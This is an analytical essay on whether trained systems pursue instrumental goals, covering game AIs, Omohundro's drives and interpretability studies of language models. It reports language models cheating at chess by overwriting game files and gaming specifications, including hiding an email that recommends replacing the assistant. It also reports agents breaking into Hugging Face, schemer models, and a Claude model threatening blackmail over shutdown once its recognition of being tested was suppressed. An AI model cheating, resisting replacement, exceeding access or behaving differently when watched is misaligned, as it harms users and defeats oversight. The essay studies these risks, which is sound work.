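The surplus keys act as a devaluation test, and the network fails it because it keeps collecting keys when they no longer help it open chests. This result fits a misplaced final goal of having keys, but it also fits a habit of moving towards any key in view. A network that acted only to open chests would behave in much the same way if it couldn't keep track of how many keys it held compared with how many chests remained.

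The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the player already holds. Occasionally the network spent the rest of a game trying to reach these key icons instead of opening the remaining chests. This counts against the simplest version of a misplaced goal, that the network wanted to have keys, because it already had them. It seems to have responded to anything that looked like a key, which suggests a habit or a faulty concept of which keys are there to collect.

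### A language model and a useless key

Program C's input has no place for a new aim, but a language model's instructions can include one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI language model, had to move through a grid to a goal square. The researchers gave it the whole grid as text and explained what the symbols for a key and a door meant. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch the key. In another set, the researchers removed the door but left the key.

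With a door in the way, the model picked up the key in 100% of runs and always reached the goal. Without a door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs and reached the goal in 98.9%. Without any retraining, the model mostly stopped collecting the key when the key had no use, as one would expect of an instrumental goal. The evidence is the drop to 17% rather than the 100% figure, because the model could not reach the goal without the key when there was a door.

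The remaining 17% may reflect a habit. Of the model's moves that were not part of a shortest route, 75% were towards the key. On an open grid, a random step would bring the player closer to the key about half the time, so the key seems to have had a moderate influence on these moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this influence comes from the model's training text, in which collecting keys usually accompanies progress in games, and that the instructions don't always override this association.

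They also made grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without the key. A key that adds no steps to the route is a poor test of whether a system is pursuing it, since a player that slightly preferred having a key and one that followed a familiar cue would choose the same route. Making the route with the key longer by one, two, then three steps would show how long a detour the model would take to get it. But a habit might also weaken with distance, so even this wouldn't settle whether the key was a final goal.

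Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations in grids without keys. A probe with a hidden layer recovered a rough map of the grid from activations recorded before the model began to reason in text, with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded one. Someone who judged the model only by the real grid would attribute these mistakes to weak pursuit of the goal, when an inaccurate picture of the grid might explain them.

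The researchers found it harder to show that the model uses this map. Replacing its activations with ones from a grid where the player or goal was elsewhere changed its moves only when they did so in every layer at once. Their probes did not test whether the model represents the key as something to collect, so the 17% describes only its behaviour.

### Go programs that give away points and lose to rings

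In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. When it was ahead, it often gave up points that a strong human player would have kept. These moves followed from how the program scored its options, though they could look like mistakes to spectators.

Suppose that an ambitious move wins by 20.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5, while a safe move wins by 1.5 points 99% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. The average margins are

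$$0.90 \times 20.5 - 0.10 \times 10.5 = 17.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99 \times 1.5 - 0.01 \times 10.5 = 1.38$$

AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning, so when it was comfortably ahead it would play a safe move where a program trying to win by as much as possible would play an ambitious one. Extra points lose their value when a player is already winning, which makes a comfortable lead a natural devaluation test. AlphaGo passes this test, which supports Gwern's view that such programs play for the win rather than for territory.

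AlphaGo's moves that gave up points when it was ahead don't show how far it relied on working out consequences during play. Training rewarded it for winning, whatever the margin, and included many positions in which it was ahead, so a habit of playing safe with a lead would have been rewarded too. The moves therefore fit both a search for the most reliable win and a habit that training adjusted to the size of the lead.

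The Go program KataGo seems to have a faulty concept, because it can lose a large circular group of stones without detecting the danger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent lets KataGo form a ring around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. This worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

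Nothing in these games suggests that KataGo had stopped playing to win. A wrong final goal, such as a preference for large groups or for territory, would probably show up in many kinds of position, but these defeats depend on rings. More likely, the network treats a ring as safe when it isn't, so even a program trying to win has no apparent reason to rescue it. As with an overvalued queen, more search helps little if the capture is still too many moves away to find.

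KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by training it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers could still beat it. An attacker that built rings won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo making 4,096 visits per move. The developers then added positions from that attacker to the training. Another attacker, which built a bigger, more oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. Both win rates are lower than the original attack achieved against a version without this training, so the repairs made the attacks harder but didn't eliminate them.

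If KataGo had learned from the first repair what makes any ring vulnerable, changing the ring's size and shape should have made little difference. It seems instead to have learned to deal with particular rings, whereas human players easily handle all of these forms. We can't tell from the defeats whether the network lacks a general concept of a surrounded group or has one that it fails to apply to large rings. An experimenter could look for an internal record of whether a group is safe and change it for the ring alone. If KataGo then defended the ring, the fault would lie in its information about the board, and its pursuit of the win would be intact. If its moves didn't change, either it doesn't use that record or its moves in such positions come from habit.

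## What follows for instrumental goals in learned systems

A queen helps with almost anything a chess player might want to do, such as checkmating quickly, promoting a pawn or holding on for a draw. Programs trained only on game results therefore learn to go after queens. Computing power, money and staying switched on are useful in the same way outside games. An influential argument in AI safety holds that capable systems will pursue such things whatever their final goals are, which is why researchers call them convergent instrumental goals.

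### Omohundro's chess-playing robot

Omohundro (2008) opens his paper on "basic AI drives" by arguing that, unless its builders take special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies drives because he expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He gives the shortest version of the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot that aims to play chess well can't play once someone switches it off, so it should try to stay on. He gives similar reasons for acquiring resources, making copies, improving its algorithms and resisting changes to its goal.

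With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has a final goal that depends on what happens later. This needs no explicit representation if goals can be patterns in behaviour.
2. Some means, such as staying switched on, helps to achieve that goal. This is a fact about the world, which nothing in the system has to represent.
3. The system has actions available that would secure the means. This depends on its outputs and surroundings, so it needs no representation either.
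4. The system tends to choose those actions. Whether this needs explicit representation depends on how the tendency arises.
5. Nothing stronger pushes the other way. This needs no representation.

Omohundro's robot satisfies the first premise because its goal covers all the chess it will ever play. A system that only picks the best move in the current position gains nothing from being switched on tomorrow. Existing chess programs also fail to satisfy the third premise because they can do little except output moves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) adds that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined it for.

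The fourth premise can hold through habit alone. Suppose a robot can play at either of two tables and wins 60% of the games it finishes. At the table by the door, people trip over its power cable and cut short 20% of its games, which then don't count as wins. The robot wins 48% of its games there and 60% at the other table, where games aren't interrupted, so training on wins strengthens whatever leads it to the other table. The robot now protects its power supply, although it needs no internal state that represents electricity or being switched off.

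Then a new cleaner starts unplugging everything near the quiet table at six o'clock. The habit doesn't help, and training would change it only after many lost games. To move away on the first evening, the robot would need to use the information that pulling the plug cuts the power and ends the game without a win. Most of the behaviour that worried Omohundro, such as breaking into another machine to make a copy, would also require this kind of information, unless training happened to reward it directly. He assumes that the system has "some ability to model the future effects of its actions", as he put it in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

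In the same talk, Omohundro argued that goals would not stay implicit for long. Developers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a system that modifies itself must ensure that later versions still serve its present goals, so it has reason to state them explicitly as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. He also warned that inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving between the three cities forever.

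The second point doesn't support the first. The theorem behind it shows that a system without such flaws behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, and a large enough lookup table could do that too. The argument's reason for writing the goal down applies only to systems that can modify themselves, and program C can't. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who worked on a formal version of the argument, described the existing case as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical" (*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*).

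### What a general agent must contain

The robot needed information about what leads to what in order to avoid the cleaner. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a broad class of agents needs such information. Each agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

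Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, where $n$ is more than 1, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Then anyone who knows how the agent acts on each goal can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every such probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

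For an event that happens half the time, a perfect agent with $n = 2$ gives a limit of 0.71, which is too loose to be useful. At $n = 101$ the limit is 0.07, or 0.10 if the agent succeeds half as often as the best one. An agent that can pursue long sequences of steps must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

The proof uses the agent's actions to estimate the probabilities in its environment. Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a light 70% of the time. Its goal is to press the button ten times and have the light come on either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its actions show which of the two it is trying for. With $r = 6$, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect robot tries for that. With $r = 7$, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so it switches. An observer who sees the switch at seven can infer that the button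 works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More presses narrow the range, and the same method works for every action in every state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent fully observes the current state, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. A single game of chess breaks the last condition, because a captured pawn never comes back. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

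Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such information if it is only asked to reach a state with its next action. To do that perfectly, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will.

Program C falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Its input has no place for a goal, so an observer can't put the questions to it. It always pursues the same goal, and its moves would be the best ones in many different environments. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the best policy for a single fixed reward reveals $n \log m$ bits about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. That is exactly enough to write down which action the policy takes in each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is 46 bits, whereas a full description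 of such an environment can take 1,900 separate probabilities. Leela may still contain a model of what follows its moves, and the patching experiments suggest it contains part of one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy encodes the model, but the agent need not use it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. In Cummins's terms, the information could be entirely inexplicit. Recovering it takes many questions and a calculation, so it need not pass the reading test, which allows only a simple reader. The theorem therefore supports a weak version of the claim about new means. A system that reliably finds ways to reach many distant goals must carry information about what leads to what, though perhaps not in any single place.

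An agent may need to know more to cope with a changed environment, such as one with a new cleaner. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle new goals in a familiar environment without all of this causal knowledge.

### A language model told to win

A chess engine and a language model may both be playing to win, but only the engine is confined to legal moves. A language model working as an agent gets its goal from instructions that change from task to task, and it can often run commands on a computer. It is much closer to the agents in the theorem than a chess engine is, although nobody has shown that a language model meets the required success rate. Agents may not need to meet the theorem's conditions exactly. In an experiment in a small artificial environment,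 Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told several language models to win against Stockfish and gave them command-line access to enter their moves. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that many of the models cheated. Some used a copy of Stockfish to choose their moves, and others overwrote the game's files. According to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*, two models tried to cheat without any encouragement, OpenAI's o1-preview in 37% of games and DeepSeek R1 in about one in ten. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them.

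The results fit the argument for instrumental goals well. Controlling the game's files helps a model win, the models could take control of them, and some did. But the models may also have learned from programming tasks that changing a file is a good way to get the required result, in which case they acted partly from habit. They may also have taken "win" to mean "make the program report a win". Telling them that only games won by legal moves count would help distinguish these explanations, much as spoiling the food did in experiments with rats.

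Later models take similar shortcuts outside chess. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users didn't intend. In one, a model working in sales can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers compare how often the assistant hides this message with how often it hides a similar message about a different product. Every leading model they tested took the shortcut at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least.

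Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of shortcuts by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training consisted of coding problems, so the difference suggests that part of what the models learned was tied to that kind of task. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the setting reduced the shortcuts substantially but did not eliminate them. This partial devaluation test suggests that some of the behaviour depends on what the user wants and some persists regardless.

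In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers, according to two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a co-author from Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

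### Reasoning about reward and learned heuristics

Understanding a scorer is useful to a system that works out how to get a high score, but much less obviously useful to one that only has habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to predict which kind of system training will produce. It treats a trained AI as a collection of cognitive patterns that "vote" for actions. A motivation is a pattern that votes for actions predicted to lead to a certain outcome, which can be as large as a high reward or as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. These are goals in Dennett's sense, because Redwood intends this only as a model of the AI's inputs and outputs and does not claim that anything inside the AI is structured like a motivation or a belief.

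Three families of motivation would do about equally well in training, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or something close to it, such as having influence after deployment. Schemers behave well in training to gain the influence to pursue a later goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that together produce the same behaviour. Examples of such aims in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* are flattering the user and writing code that handles only the known test cases. Program C's preferences for extra queens and a safe king would also be a kludge. All three families lead to the same actions in training, so we can't tell from a good training record which one a system has.

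Since many patterns influence the output at once, a single AI can contain both explicit reasoning about reward and heuristics for particular situations. A comment under the forum post *Physics of RL* explains why varied training might favour the reasoning. If training covers a hundred kinds of task equally, it strengthens a heuristic that works for one kind only 1% of the time. It can strengthen a general habit of working out what will score well on every task, provided that what the AI learns in one task carries over to the others. Explicit reasoning might also lead an AI to try strategies it would not otherwise have found, even if it reasons badly at first. Chess training covers only one kind of task, so it lacks the variety that might favour explicit reasoning.

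The opposing view is that learned systems may have only heuristics. Turner argues that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it, which implies that training shapes, or "chisels", a set of patterns that each respond to certain circumstances. Several of the systems already described look like this, including the network that kept collecting surplus keys and KataGo, which had trouble with large rings. Even a model's written reasoning about reward could be another learned response, which appears in tasks that resemble a graded test and has little influence elsewhere.

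Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some evidence for each side when they varied how long models could reason. If shortcuts were instinctive, more reasoning might let a model reconsider them, and if they came from deliberate calculation, more reasoning should produce more of them. All the models took shortcuts more often with high reasoning than with low, though the difference was often small and every model had at least one setting where the effect was reversed. However, the two Claude models took shortcuts at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Written reasoning is therefore unnecessary for this behaviour but seems to add to it. These results favour a mixture of heuristics and deliberate calculation, at least in language models, but they don't show how the two would combine in a situation unlike any in training, where the heuristics don't apply.

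### A candidate for explicit representation in language models

A language model can also reason without writing anything down, and in July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for reading some of this silent reasoning. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for activity that disposes a model to say a certain word at some later point. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text. The researchers calculate how a small change there would affect the last layer's activations at the same position and at later positions $t'$, and average the result over a thousand texts:

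$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the activations by this matrix and passing the result to the model's output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because the activity in one text might lead to a word for reasons specific to that text. The researchers call the set of activity patterns corresponding to these words the J-space.

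Some of its contents pass all three tests for explicit representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the method finds it in the activations partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency accordingly.

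Another experiment resembles the problem of the queen. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. All three tasks depend on the passage's language, but only the first two use the J-space's representation of it. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, the model still produced fluent text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

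Information outside the J-space can still be explicit. The model may well have another readable state for Spanish that controls its writing but isn't connected with saying the word. The researchers also acknowledge that the method is approximate. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, which excludes an aim like "keep access to the server until the job is finished."

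Finding a concept in the J-space also doesn't show what the model does with it. Anthropic examined a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary programming requests, its J-space contained "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of the response, while an unmodified model's did not. This is a useful warning sign, but the same words might appear in a model that was checking other code for fraud. To show that they are part of a goal, researchers would have to replace them with another aim and see the model do something other than sabotage.

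### What inspection and behavioural tests can miss

The robot at the quiet table reliably avoids the place where it loses power, but a search for represented aims would find nothing wrong with it because it has no state for staying switched on. A language model could similarly have a habit of keeping its access to a computer, if runs in which it did so had gone better in training. Removing every trace of "survival" from its J-space might not change this habit, just as replacing "Spanish" did not stop the model from writing Spanish.

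Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. They can miss an aim that a system represents when other influences stop it from acting on that aim, as when Leela finds a winning move but doesn't play it. Anthropic found a more worrying case when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but while it read the emails, its J-space contained "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

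This shows that the model's perfect record in the ordinary test depended partly on its recognition that the situation was staged, which might be absent in real use. Arghal and colleagues, who ran the study of the useless key, warn of a related possibility, that a system with the wrong internal goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves those goals. The blackmail experiment doesn't establish that the model had a goal of staying switched on, because any careful reader of those emails would think of blackmail, and switching off part of a network can put it in a state that no real text would produce.

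A habit of securing some means to an end should show up in situations like those in training, where ordinary behavioural tests are most likely to find it, and it is unlikely to produce a new way of securing the same means. An explicit aim combined with a model of the world could produce one, and the first sign of that aim might be an action that no tester had thought to look for. A tester can check for such an aim by blocking the familiar route to the means, leaving open a route that never came up in training, and observing whether the system takes it. If it doesn't, the tester still has to find out whether the system had no such aim, missed the route, or recognised the test.
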